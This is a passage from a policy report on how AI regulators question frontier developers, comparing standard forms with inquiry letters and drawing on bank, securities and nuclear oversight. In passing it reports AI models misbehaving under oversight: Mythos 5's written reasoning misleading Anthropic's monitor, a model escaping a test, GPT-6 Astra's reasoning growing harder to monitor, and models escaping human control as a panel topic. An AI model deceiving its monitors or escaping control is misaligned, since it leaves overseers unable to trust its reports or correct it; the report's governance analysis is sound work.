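Money is only part of the centre's problem. NIST expected the centre to publish four evaluation reports in 2027 without the funding increase and eight with it. By August 2026 Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre has had no permanent director since July. Companies cooperate with it voluntarily, so it cannot compel a developer to answer a question or hand over a model.

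The UK AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times the American centre's. The British government set it up without statutory powers, so it has tested models by agreement with their developers. The institute has therefore been better placed than the AI Office to find out what a model does, but less able to demand an explanation from an unwilling company.

New York is creating an office for frontier AI in its Department of Financial Services. The department has long experience examining banks and insurers, but the new office will have to find people who understand AI models. The office gets its authority from the RAISE Act, which doesn't require developers to start reporting until January 2027.

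### Borrowing expertise

The EU has gone furthest in arranging outside help. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics, for renewable two-year terms, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. At least four fifths of the members must come from the EU or a few closely associated countries, but the panel also includes Americans, Britons and Canadians, whom the AI Office could not hire for its contract posts.

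Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the panel can prompt questions to a company in two ways:

- It can send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk. This takes a simple majority, or 31 of the 60 members. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model, order measures or close the alert.
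- One member in charge of a task can ask the Commission to send a company a request for information, with the backing of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The member has to show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office again has two weeks, and it may refuse.

In both cases the two weeks begin only once the file is complete, and the office can ask for more evidence before then. If a company answers a request that the panel prompted, only the member in charge and up to two colleagues may read the reply, for a limited time. These limits protect trade secrets, but they keep the evidence from at least 57 of the 60 experts. The Commission pays members only for work that the AI Office has asked for. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative get their expenses at most, so the panel's most independent work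 depends on volunteers.

On 9 October 2026, 80 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the panel held a special meeting about models escaping human control, models that are hard to monitor, and AI that improves itself. It has since contributed questions to the requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission doesn't separate the panel's questions from its own staff's, so outsiders can't tell how much the panel improved the requests.

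Besides the panel, the AI Office has a lead scientific adviser. According to the job advertisement, quoted by Euronews (2025), the adviser would lead the office's scientific approach to general-purpose AI and focus on testing and evaluation. Before the Commission filled the post, Petropoulos and Reddel argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the adviser would strongly influence hiring and that the Commission should look beyond its own staff. Applications closed in December 2024, but the Commission took until summer 2026 to announce an external appointee, University of Oxford professor Alessandro Abate.

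One adviser cannot know biology, cybersecurity and model training equally well, so the adviser is most useful for telling the office whom to ask. The European Commission still listed Abate as a panel member on a page last updated on 5 November. If the list is current, Abate also advises the office that the panel is supposed to alert, which makes the panel a slightly weaker check on that office.

Outside evaluators such as METR have the most practical experience of testing frontier models, but they depend on developers for access and sometimes for income. Under the panel's rules, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. A strict reading of this rule would exclude many of the best evaluators, while a loose one would admit people who hope to win a contract with a provider. When the Commission hires a panel member to evaluate a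 model, it must check whether the evaluation would affect the member's work for the panel and, if so, give that panel work to a colleague. Europe has so few specialists that officials will often compete for the same people.

A regulator can also borrow staff from another agency. The EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic has offered access to its Mythos model, supports the department that contains the AI Office. Secondees arrive trained, but they take what they have learned with them when they return to their own agency. Losing staff also weakens the lending agency, and may weaken a small one badly. In October the White House was planning to take three senior officials from CAISSI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information. A developer could also lend staff, but they would be questioning their past and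 future colleagues.

AI tools can read replies faster than any secondee, list the questions that a company skipped, and compare an answer with last year's. They are less reliable at judging explanations. A company's account could mislead the tool, much as Mythos 5's written reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor, so officials should first have the tool read the records without that account. The best models also come from the companies that the regulator supervises. A regulator that used Claude to assess Anthropic's replies would need to run it where Anthropic could not see the text, and should check its findings against those of another developer's model.

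### Capture by job prospects and by shared outlook

Officials who work closely with a company may come to serve its interests instead of the public's, which scholars call regulatory capture. One cause is that an official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Another is that officials who admire a company's researchers and talk to them every week may start to accept the arguments that reassure the researchers. This second cause is harder to detect because the officials are sincere.

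Regulatory capture is more serious when officials write their own questions than when they use a fixed form. An official who wants to go easy on a company cannot delete a field from a form, and anyone who sees the completed form can see which answers are missing. In an inquiry, the same official can leave out an awkward question, accept a vague reply or let a deadline slip. Usually nothing on file shows that anyone considered asking the question, and confidentiality keeps outsiders from finding out. Companies can lobby the people who draft a form too, but they have to do it before the form is final, while rivals and campaigners are watching.

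Officials who regulate frontier AI have an especially strong incentive to favour possible future employers, because a handful of developers employ most of the people who understand the models and can pay far more than the state. The AI Office's contracts strengthen that incentive, because staff on them must leave within six years and their best-paid options are likely to be at AI developers. The Commission applies conflict-of-interest rules to these posts, but the rules can't remove the incentive.

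A regulator that refuses to hire from developers avoids some of this but loses the people who know the most. Politics can also interfere with staffing. Collin Burns lasted less than a week as director of the American centre in April 2026. Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, relays a Washington Post report that officials pushed Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the Trump administration was in dispute. If so, the centre lost an expert before anyone could see whether he would favour his old employer. In June the Commerce Department used an export-control directive that in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models for part of the month. A company that has been through this may suspect that an official's questions are meant to find evidence to use against it. Officials with discretion can be too harsh on an unpopular company as well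 as too soft on a friendly one.

Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's new reporting line to the White House could lead officials to mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. Others hoped the change would bring the centre more attention and money.

Peter Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) draws on other industries to propose several remedies, including rotating supervisors between companies at least every five years. A newcomer may question something that a predecessor had stopped noticing, but has to learn the company's organisation from scratch. Five years is a very long time in this field, since ChatGPT did not exist in December 2021. Rotation every two years would suit AI better, with a long handover and good notes.

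Wills also suggests waiting periods of several years before an official may join a supervised company. They directly address job prospects but make recruitment harder, particularly if the regulator offers only a one-year contract. A regulator that wants waiting periods should probably offer permanent posts, or pay former officials while they wait.

A less expensive option is to have a colleague who has never met the company read the draft letter and the reply and list what the letter didn't ask. Wills would go further and give someone the standing role of devil's advocate. The EU's scientific panel can do part of this job, because the AI Office has to give the panel its reasons for refusing a request and report regularly on its decisions to the European AI Board, where the member states are represented. This creates a record when officials decline a question from the panel, but not when they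 never think of a question or drop it themselves.

Regulators can also put the same question to every developer at once, so that a less demanding letter to one of them stands out. They can publish their questions too, so that outsiders can point out any they missed. It is better to do this after the replies arrive, so that companies can't rehearse, and to withhold anything that would reveal a security weakness. The Commission's short November summary of its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic is a step in this direction. It is too general to show whether the letters missed anything, but it lets the public see that officials asked for information about every breach.

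### Where a weak regulator should start

Some regulators will have a dozen staff or fewer and no AI researchers. One view is that these regulators should start with forms. Outside experts can draft a form once, junior staff can check it for blanks, and every company gets the same treatment. Officials who don't understand a subject may accept a poor answer to their own question, and a company's lawyers will soon notice. Completed forms also give officials a baseline, so they can at least see which company is unusual before they write to it.

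*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, recommends that governments begin with broad principles, have regulators and outside parties watch closely how developers apply them, build expertise urgently, and make the rules more specific over time. The paper is about safety requirements in general, but the choice between rules and principles is similar to the choice between forms and questions. Officials can check many specific rules with a form, but to judge whether a company meets a principle such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", they have to ask how it works.

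Schuett and colleagues accept that principles cost more to enforce, and they assume that regulators have limited expertise. They still prefer principles to detailed rules such as fixed forms, because they think regulators are better at judging what a company does than at writing detailed rules for it. They add that heavier use of rules might be preferable if this assumption is wrong. The assumption is plausible for a company's monitoring or testing, where officials can judge transcripts and test results. It is less plausible for a subject such as virology, where an official without training could not tell a good test from a bad one.

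People who favour asking first also argue that officials learn by doing it. Reading a completed form teaches officials little that its drafters didn't already know, though filling it in teaches the company's staff what the regulator wants. A disappointing reply to a letter shows officials how to word the next one. The EU's questions became sharper between August and the autumn, which fits this argument. But in the same weeks new incidents made headlines and the panel's experts began to contribute, so practice may explain little of the improvement.

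A badly worded letter does less harm than a badly designed form, because it wastes a month of one company's time, while the form can collect useless answers from every company until the next revision. But letters take more staff time than forms. Six officials who each handle two of 12 companies cannot investigate any of them properly. If three officials were assigned to each of two companies, nobody would be watching the other ten.

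A weak regulator should probably start with a very short form for every company, limited to facts that take no expertise to define or check for completeness, such as the names of models and the dates of incidents. It should assign most of its staff to question one or two developers in depth, with borrowed experts reviewing the draft questions. It can add fields to the form as it learns from the replies which facts matter. A body without legal powers, such as CAISSI, would have to rely on companies' goodwill for both the form and the questioning, and may learn more from testing the models it can get.

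Officials who learn this way need to write down which questions failed and why. Otherwise the regulator loses that knowledge when they leave, which at the AI Office could be after a single year.

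## What bank examination, securities review and nuclear licensing show

The EU AI Office sent its first formal questions in August 2026, so it has had little time to learn which ones work. Regulators of banks, listed companies and nuclear plants have been questioning firms for decades. In all three fields, firms file a document in a more or less standard format, and officials read it before writing questions specific to that firm. Researchers and government auditors have studied what this questioning achieves and what it costs.

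### One bank examination from start to finish

Every quarter, American banks file a standard financial report, usually called the Call Report. Its fields include loans by category, overdue loans, deposits, and capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses). Regulators use these figures to produce a second standard report, the Uniform Bank Performance Report, which compares each bank's ratios with those of similar banks.

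Suppose a bank's Call Reports show that loans on office buildings have grown from 20% to 45% of its lending in two years, while the money it sets aside for losses has hardly changed. At similar banks, office loans make up 25% of lending. These figures give examiners an obvious place to start, though they don't explain the growth.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and examines many banks, appoints an examiner-in-charge who, according to the FDIC's *Risk Scoping Activities*, sets the scope, allocates staff, writes a planning memorandum and limits the request list to what is necessary. In its *Risk-Focused, Forward-Looking Safety and Soundness Supervision*, the FDIC tells examiners to fit their work to each bank's business, complexity and risks, and they do not have to carry out every procedure at every bank.

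Examiners then send the bank a request letter. The FDIC's *Pre-Examination Planning* (2009) says that the letter for consumer protection examinations combines a list of information and documents with a request for an electronic data download. A letter about office loans might ask for the lending policy, the minutes of the board meeting that approved the growth in these loans, and a file listing every office loan. With the full list, examiners can choose for themselves which loans to inspect.

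The examiner-in-charge combines the bank's reply with the agency's own records and material from third parties. The FDIC expects the examiner to use these to produce a risk profile, a scope memorandum and a plan for the visit. The examiner also forms a first view of whether the bank's managers and board understand and control their risks.

During the visit, examiners read loan files and interview the people who made the decisions. In this example, they might find that the bank had valued half the buildings using pre-pandemic rents. They would ask the head of lending why nobody had updated the valuations, and then ask a junior loan officer the same thing.

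Examiners discuss their findings with management and write a report for the board. They rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market movements. They list the serious problems, usually with a date for fixing them, and check later whether the bank has fixed them. If it hasn't, the agency can issue a formal order. The bank may also have to correct its Call Report, because a bank that overvalues buildings understates its losses.

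The standard report influences examiners' questions at nearly every stage. The OCC, which supervises national banks, told examiners in a handbook from the early 2000s to plan examinations with the performance report and its surveillance databases. The FDIC's *Report of Examination Instructions* (2023) refers examiners back to the Call Report when they write up their findings. Relying on standard reports saves a lot of time but also draws attention to risks that already have a field on the form. If a bank takes a new kind of risk that doesn't show up in any ratio, examiners have to find it some other way.

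An AI regulator could use a form in the same way, to decide what its letters should ask about, but it would need to work faster than bank examiners. According to RegAlert's *FDIC Updates its Consumer Compliance Examination Schedule* (2025), the FDIC examines banks for consumer protection every 24 to 78 months, depending on their size and ratings. Examinations of financial soundness are more frequent, typically every 12 to 18 months, but a frontier developer can replace its best model several times in that period.

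### Permanent teams at the largest banks

Regulators monitor the largest banks continuously, not just during scheduled visits. In 2014, each of the eight most important bank holding companies had a Federal Reserve team of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on it. The banks send internal reports daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly, and the teams spend most of their time reading them. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes this work from inside the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The teams also meet regularly with the bank's staff and ask questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"

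That question would be hard to put on a form, because the official needs to know which decision to ask about. A permanent team is likely to know because it has followed the bank for months.

These teams are a small part of the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff, which Lucca and Townsend put at about 4,500 in 2015, around 50% more than before the financial crisis. Eight teams of 20 would be 160 people, or under 4% of the total. Most supervisors work on smaller banks, on subjects that affect many banks, or in support of their colleagues.

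Eisenbach and colleagues explain what supervisors do but do not try to measure whether it works. The effect is hard to measure because supervisors give more attention to banks that are already in trouble. In a simple comparison, heavily supervised banks would do worse than others even if supervision helped them.

### Studies of whether bank examiners make a difference

Examiners can improve the accuracy of the form itself. Costello, Granja and Weber (2019), in *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?*, studied how often, from 2001 to 2010, American commercial banks had to correct Call Reports that overstated their capital. Many banks have both a state and a federal regulator, so the researchers could measure how lenient a state was by comparing its confidential ratings with federal ratings of the same banks.

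Banks with a stricter state regulator were significantly more likely to correct their reports and to lower their stated income. According to Chicago Booth's *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?*, the effect grew stronger in 2007, when the first signs of the housing crisis appeared. It weakened after 2008, when even lenient regulators had begun to examine banks more closely. It was also stronger among banks with riskier assets.

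Banks in every state had to report the same information on the Call Report, so the form can't account for the difference. Banks seem to have answered more accurately when someone was likely to question them. However, strict states may differ from lenient ones in other ways. A correction also shows only that a regulator found one error, and gives little indication of how many others remained.

The measure of leniency comes from *Inconsistent Regulators*, a 2014 study by the economist Sumit Agarwal and three co-authors. Federal and state agencies take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a rotation the banks do not choose. The study could therefore compare different examiners' ratings of the same bank, much as in an experiment. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. Where the two disagreed more, banks failed more often, which suggests that the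 lenient ratings were less accurate.

Both sets of examiners had the same Call Reports, similar powers and a common rating scale. The result suggests a risk in relying on officials' judgment, since two competent regulators could question the same AI developer and reach different conclusions. But a second examiner can also catch what the first let pass.

A standard field is also vulnerable when it asks a company to estimate its own risk. Large banks report a figure called value at risk, often defined as the loss that their trading should exceed on only 1% of days, or two or three days a year. A bank that reports a higher figure must hold more capital. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compared these estimates with actual losses. In the quarter after a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded the reported figure substantially more often. The pattern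 was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed accurate figures.

An AI developer close to a risk threshold would have a similar reason to choose a favourable estimate, but nobody can check an estimate of catastrophic AI risk the way supervisors check a bank's estimate. Supervisors can compare a bank's estimate with what happened every trading day, so they can tell within a year or so if the bank was too optimistic.

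Researchers have also studied what happens when inspectors examine a bank's files. Andrea Passalacqua and co-authors studied inspections by the Bank of Italy, which selected banks in a partly unpredictable way. Inspected banks reclassified more of their loans as bad and cut credit to weak firms. In Portugal, Bonfim, Cerqueiro, Degryse and Ongena studied inspections during the sovereign debt crisis. An inspected bank became about 20% less likely to refinance "zombie" firms, which survive only because banks keep lending to them.

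Banks in both countries were already reporting their bad loans to the authorities. Inspectors made a difference because the banks had decided for themselves which loans counted as bad, and had counted too few. A count of safety incidents at an AI company similarly depends on what the company decides to count as an incident.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors can find a problem and still fail to get it fixed. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew about $42 billion. The bank had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Seven weeks after the collapse, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision of the bank.

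When the bank collapsed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In late 2021 examiners issued six findings about how it would cope if it ran short of cash. In 2020, 2021 and 2022 they noticed weaknesses in how it handled interest rate risk, but they made no formal finding about them until November 2022. They were planning to lower the related rating when the bank failed. Staff had spent more than seven months preparing a relatively mild enforcement measure, which they never delivered.

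The review also concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, so better questions would have helped in places. But supervisors knew enough to act sooner. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Under such pressure, requesting more information can become a way to put off a decision. An AI regulator could easily do the same, since there is always more to ask about a frontier model.

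The findings were confidential, so depositors and investors could not react to them. *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) argues that such secrecy makes it harder for markets to price a bank's risk, and that disclosure would reveal how competent supervisors are and give them a stronger incentive to do their job. However, publishing the 31 findings might have started the run earlier. This objection is weaker for AI developers because they have no depositors, although some findings would be useful to attackers.

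### Questions about an annual report

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is much more open about its questions. Listed American companies file an annual report on a standard form, the 10-K, with fixed headings for the business, its risks and its accounts. The law requires the SEC to review every listed company at least once every three years. If the staff find something unclear or incomplete, they send a comment letter, and the company normally has ten business days to answer or ask for more time. The company may have to explain what it reported, promise a change in the next report, or amend the current one, and there can be several rounds of letters.

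Since 2005 the SEC has published these letters and the replies after a review ends, and it now waits at least 20 business days before doing so. Researchers can therefore see the question, the answer and the next year's filing, which is impossible with bank examinations.

In a 2017 study, Johnston and Petacchi examined companies that had received comment letters from the SEC. Afterwards, share prices responded more strongly to the companies' earnings announcements. Dealers also narrowed the part of the gap between their buying and selling prices that protects them against better-informed traders. Both changes suggest that investors trusted the companies' figures more. However, the SEC does not choose companies at random, so some might have improved without a letter.

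The letters also affected companies that never received one. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018) found that companies changed the risk section of their annual reports more after the SEC had commented on the risk disclosures of an industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers. They also added more detail about their own circumstances. The staff thus improved several reports with one letter. A published question to one AI developer could have the same effect on the others, particularly because there are so few developers.

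The typical annual report nevertheless roughly doubled in length between 1996 and 2013, according to Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence's analysis of 10-K filings. The reports also contained more boilerplate and repetition, and became less specific and harder to read. Three of the 150 topics identified in the analysis accounted for nearly all the growth: fair value accounting, internal controls and risk factors. New disclosure requirements explained most of the added length.

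These findings are compatible. The requirements applied to every company, and companies responded with text that would satisfy a reader checking for the required heading. Comment letters pointed out particular omissions, and some companies responded with facts. The letters did not stop the general trend toward longer disclosures, and a lawyer who has seen a rival company receive one may add another paragraph of warnings. An AI regulator that added headings to the system card every year should expect it to grow in the same way.

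### Thousands of questions about a reactor

To get a licence for a nuclear plant, an applicant submits a long technical file to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in a prescribed format. If the staff can't reach a safety conclusion from the file, they send a request for additional information. The NRC can deny the application if the applicant doesn't answer within 30 days or another agreed period. The AI Office sends similar requests, but a developer in the EU doesn't need a licence and can keep its model on the market while it drafts a reply.

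*Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018), by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, counts the NRC's questions. The table shows the five designs in the paper's data that the NRC had certified by 2018.

| Reactor design | Submitted | Questions | Review time (years) | Review cost (2017 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABWR | 1987 | 2,317 | 9.6 | $32.1 million |
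| System 80+ | 1989 | 532 | 8.1 | $24.1 million |
| AP600 | 1992 | 5,005 | 7.5 | $41.0 million |
| AP1000, including a later amendment | 2002 | 7,022 | 8.4 | $55.4 million |
| ESBWR | 2005 | 7,345 | 9.1 | $78.4 million |

The NRC asked even more questions about two designs it had not certified. It had asked 8,055 about one before the review stopped, and 9,044 about another that was still under review after almost ten years.

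The Nuclear Energy Institute argues that this is excessive, because the newer designs are safer and the increase in cost goes beyond what new rules required. It gives examples of staff asking for details irrelevant to safety, or reopening matters the agency had already approved. Its members pay for the reviews, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But its criticism is specific enough to be useful to any regulator that writes its own questions. For instance, the institute objects to requests that don't mention any standard the answer has to meet, because the applicant then has to guess how much information is enough.

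The figures do not show that questions caused the delay. The staff asked almost 14 times as many questions about the ESBWR as about the System 80+, but the review took only a year longer. The ABWR drew fewer than half as many questions as the AP600, but its review took two years longer. Cost follows the number of questions more closely than review time does, though cost and questions may both have risen because the applications became longer and more complicated.

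Finan (2025), in *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency*, attributes much of the time to other stages. Legal, management and advisory committee reviews have at times taken about a third of the schedule for a safety evaluation, and a mandatory hearing has typically added six months. Some applicants slowed their own projects for business reasons. The NRC first planned 27 months for a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming, then cut this to 19, largely by carrying out reviews in parallel. It planned just under 17 months for a later project in Tennessee.

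### What auditors found, and how the NRC writes questions now

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the NRC's requests for information twice. GAO's *Nuclear Energy* (2007) noted that the NRC had no mechanism to avoid asking several applicants for information unnecessarily. If three applicants left out the same fact, the NRC could ask for it once in its application instructions.

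Ten years later, GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2017) reported that the offices sending these requests did not specifically track how many they had issued. The agency handled more than 2,500 applications a year, so it could not say how many of them it had questioned or whether the number was rising. Licence holders who spoke to GAO were generally satisfied, and some saw the questions as a natural part of dealing with a regulator. They commonly complained that the agency's expectations of an application differed from what they had understood, and that agency staff sometimes departed from their own guidance. GAO made no recommendations, because the agency was already revising its procedures.

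Under the NRC's revised instructions, *Processing Requests for Additional Information* (2021), each request has three parts: the rule that applies, the problem with the application, and the information the staff need. In a model example, an applicant claims that 11 radioactive substances will not be in the air where workers handle fuel, but the plant's existing safety report lists them in very small quantities. In their request, the staff cite the radiation limits, point out the discrepancy, explain that workers could receive a higher dose, and ask for the assumptions behind the claim.

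Before sending a request, staff are supposed to draft their safety evaluation and leave "holes" where they lack information, and every question should fill a hole. This is a good test for any inquiry, because an official who doesn't know where an answer would go in the final assessment probably doesn't need it. But a draft with a fixed structure won't have a hole for a danger that nobody has thought of.

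The NRC also tells staff to avoid open-ended questions and to aim for a single round. Managers must approve any second round, after considering whether a call, a meeting or an inspection of documents would work better. In a 2017 internal audit, the NRC found little need for second rounds, and most licence holders answered within 30 days or by an agreed date. Staff can work this way because they have a complete application and detailed standards to compare it with. An official asking why an AI model escaped from a test has neither, and so would find it harder to avoid open questions and follow-ups.

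The NRC has shifted some of its questioning to audits, in which staff read the applicant's internal documents and talk to its engineers. Staff then ask in writing only for what the official record needs, sometimes a yes or no to confirm a figure they have already seen. The Nuclear Energy Institute credits audits with reducing written questions and keeping reviews on schedule. But it complains that some audits have turned into open-ended exploration, and it found no clear saving. The developer NuScale had spent about $28 million on fees after 14 months and expected a final bill of $55 million to $65 million, compared with the NRC's first forecast of $40 million.

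The NRC now counts its requests. Its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) lists 71 for the first three months of 2026. In the next three months the agency issued 193, more than half of them to fuel facilities. These totals can't be compared with the thousands in the table, because one request may contain several questions. They also leave out a lot of the questioning. The agency reported no formal requests to applicants for new construction permits or combined licences in either quarter, though it was reviewing several such applications. Its staff presumably relied on audits and meetings instead.

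Reviews have also become faster. In 2026 the NRC reported that it had completed more than 700 licensing actions for operating reactors, 90% of them ahead of schedule, and had cut its estimates of review time by roughly 40%. From October 2025 to March 2026, it hired 17 staff and lost 289. Reviews may be faster because of better procedures, less thorough questioning or both, and the schedule figures aren't enough to tell which.

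### The case for supervising AI developers

Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, argues for giving AI regulators powers like those of bank supervisors, which would let them gather private information without opening a formal investigation. Wills starts with a law that bans certain activities, such as training a model above a threshold of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision.

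Developers would first send regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could then request more information about anything worrying, sit in on internal meetings and question staff at any level. At first they might mostly pass on good practice from one developer to another. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or withdraw a licence. Because they would see inside each company, they could also learn about unreleased models.

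Wills thinks this suits a field where the most serious risks are still speculative and detailed rules soon go out of date. The government could build expertise and an early warning system before deciding what to prohibit. Companies would also have a reason to be candid if candour led to lighter oversight.

Wills accepts that supervision has serious drawbacks. Officials may use their discretion arbitrarily, grow too close to the industry or obstruct useful work. Companies may not know how to comply, and an agency that holds their secrets becomes a target for hackers. He therefore argues in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* that governments should use supervision only if no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the dangers of discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He believes frontier AI meets all three conditions. The first is the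 most debatable, since few governments have tried the alternatives for long.

A later version of the argument calls for supervision that is also dedicated and continuous. Dedicated means that each developer has its own team, as the largest banks do. Continuous means that information arrives all the time, with occasional deeper investigations. The argument has five steps:

1. Companies learn to game predictable reports, and a supervisor who can ask for anything is harder to game.
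2. Developers are too complicated for officials to understand through occasional visits.
3. Danger can grow quickly between scheduled examinations, especially when a company uses its newest models for its own research.
4. An accident could be costly enough to justify the expense.
5. There are few companies at the frontier, so the total expense is manageable.

On this view, only banking and nuclear power now have the full arrangement, and AI shares the features that justify it there. This inference is questionable because governments may have adopted the arrangement for political reasons, such as after a frightening accident. Supporters of the argument concede this. They also concede that supervisors depend heavily on companies to select and summarise information, and that people who want to keep a secret can talk in person.

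Placing teams as large as the Federal Reserve's at five AI developers would take 75 to 100 people, a modest number by the standards of banking. Nuclear inspection takes fewer people per site. In 2025 the NRC spent an average of 5,081 staff hours on inspection-related work at each operating site, equivalent to about three full-time people. But a reactor changes little from one year to the next, and inspectors know what a normal one looks like.

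### Where the comparison breaks down

Because there are so few frontier AI developers, a regulator could get to know each one well, which no banking agency could do with thousands of banks. This advantage may not last, since capabilities that only a few companies can build today usually become cheaper to build.

The comparison is weaker on measuring risk. Bank supervisors have capital ratios, and nuclear engineers estimate how often a reactor core is likely to suffer damage. People in each industry argue about these numbers but agree on what they mean and roughly how much risk is too much. AI has no equivalent measure. Supporters of dedicated supervision say this strengthens their case, because officials who can't write a good rule need freedom to investigate. That is a fair argument for letting officials ask questions, but it is much less convincing on when they should act. Supervisors at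 Silicon Valley Bank hesitated even though they had accepted measures, written standards and 31 findings, and a supervisor who ordered an AI developer to stop would have much less to support the decision.

Regulators of AI also lack a long record of failures. Agarwal and his co-authors could link lenient ratings to bank failures because many banks had failed. Nuclear accidents are rare, but plants have reported equipment faults and unplanned shutdowns for decades.

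With a dozen AI developers, even a large effect of strict supervision would be hard to detect. Suppose six developers have strict supervisors and each has a 5% chance of a serious accident per year, while the other six have lenient supervisors and a 10% chance each. Over five years, the expected number of accidents would be 1.5 in the first group and 3 in the second, but there is a 31% chance that the first group would have at least as many as the second. Researchers could count near misses instead, since these are more common, but strict supervisors would hear about more of them, which would make their companies look more dangerous.

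## Choosing an instrument and combining the two

Bank and nuclear regulators worked out long ago which facts belong in a standard filing and which they should ask about separately. An AI regulator has to decide this for each fact it wants, with little experience of either instrument. Five questions settle most cases:

1. Would two honest companies understand the question in the same way? If not, officials should write to one or two companies first, because a form would collect answers that nobody can compare.
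2. Does anyone need to compare the answers across companies, or publish them? If so, the fact belongs on a form as soon as officials can define it. If it matters at only one company, a letter is enough.
3. Will the question still be worth asking in two years? A figure that changes every month can go on a form that companies file often, but a question that soon becomes obsolete belongs in a letter.
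4. Can a company improve its answer without improving its safety? If so, officials should ask for existing records, or ask without warning.
5. Can officials tell a good reply from a bad one? If not, they should borrow an expert before they send an open question, or settle for a figure that they can check.

The definition comes first because officials can't compare, publish or check an answer that means something different at each company. The later questions often lead to different choices of instrument, and then it usually helps to use both, with a number or a date on the form and the explanation in a letter.

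### Four facts

| Fact | Same meaning at every company? | Need to compare? | Will the question last? | Easy to prepare an answer? | Can officials judge it? | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Only with counting rules | Yes | Mostly | Mainly near a threshold | Yes, with computing records | Form |
| Incident counts | Only with a definition and details of the search | Yes | Yes | Yes, by searching less | Partly | Form, then a letter after a serious incident |
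| Reasoning behind a safety threshold | No | Helpful | Yes | Yes | With a specialist | Letter |
| Whether a model's reasoning is getting harder to monitor | Not yet | Yes | Probably | Partly | With a specialist | Letter now, form later |

Even training compute, the amount of computation that goes into a model, can be counted in different ways, though it seems the easiest of the four to define. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that a company could include or leave out the computation it used to generate artificial training data, repeat work after a crash, and try experimental techniques that achieved nothing. If a model keeps learning after its release, even running it might count as training.

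Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^25 operations on a model's main training run and 1.2 × 10^25 on later training. It spends another 1 × 10^25 on generating data and 0.5 × 10^25 on repeating work after crashes. The total is 9.2 × 10^25 without the last two items and 10.7 × 10^25 with them, so whether the model crosses a threshold of 10^26 depends on which items count. Officials can avoid much of the dispute over what to count by asking for the four figures separately and adding them up themselves, though they would still have to check the figures. According to Uuk, three civil society groups urged EU leaders in November 2026 to build the capacity to verify what developers report about computing power and test results.

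An incident count needs even more context. Suppose two developers each have four serious incidents in their records. One searches all its records and reports four. The other searches a random 1% and has about a 96% chance of reporting none. Officials should therefore use the form to ask how much of its records a company searched and how, as well as what it found. If a company reports an incident, they can then write to ask about the cause, which a count doesn't include.

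The reasoning behind a safety threshold is harder to put on a form. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice have to justify the level of risk they accept, but Martino Lena points out that they have a good deal of discretion over what counts as an adequate justification and how much of it to give. A larger text box would probably lead companies to write more without giving more reasons. The form should record the threshold, the date it last changed and who approved it. Officials can then ask a company that has changed its threshold for the memo or minutes from when it made the change.

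The last fact has no common measure yet. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that monitoring the model's written reasoning had become harder and less reliable. Martino Lena writes that OpenAI released the model anyway, treated its alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept a further loss. Officials could ask how often the monitor catches misbehaviour by Astra and by its predecessor on the same test, how large a drop would count as a further loss, and who would decide.

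If several developers can answer the question about detection rates, officials could add it to the disclosure form before the developers agree on a test. Officials could then see whether each company's rate was rising or falling, though they couldn't compare one company's 70% with another's 80%. If rates were falling at most companies, the problem would probably go beyond one company's methods.

### A combined regime, step by step

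The regulator starts with a short form that every developer files each quarter. About 15 fields would cover the models the developer is training or using, including internal ones, computing figures, its search for incidents and what it found, any changed thresholds, and any safeguard that was off or did not cover all traffic.

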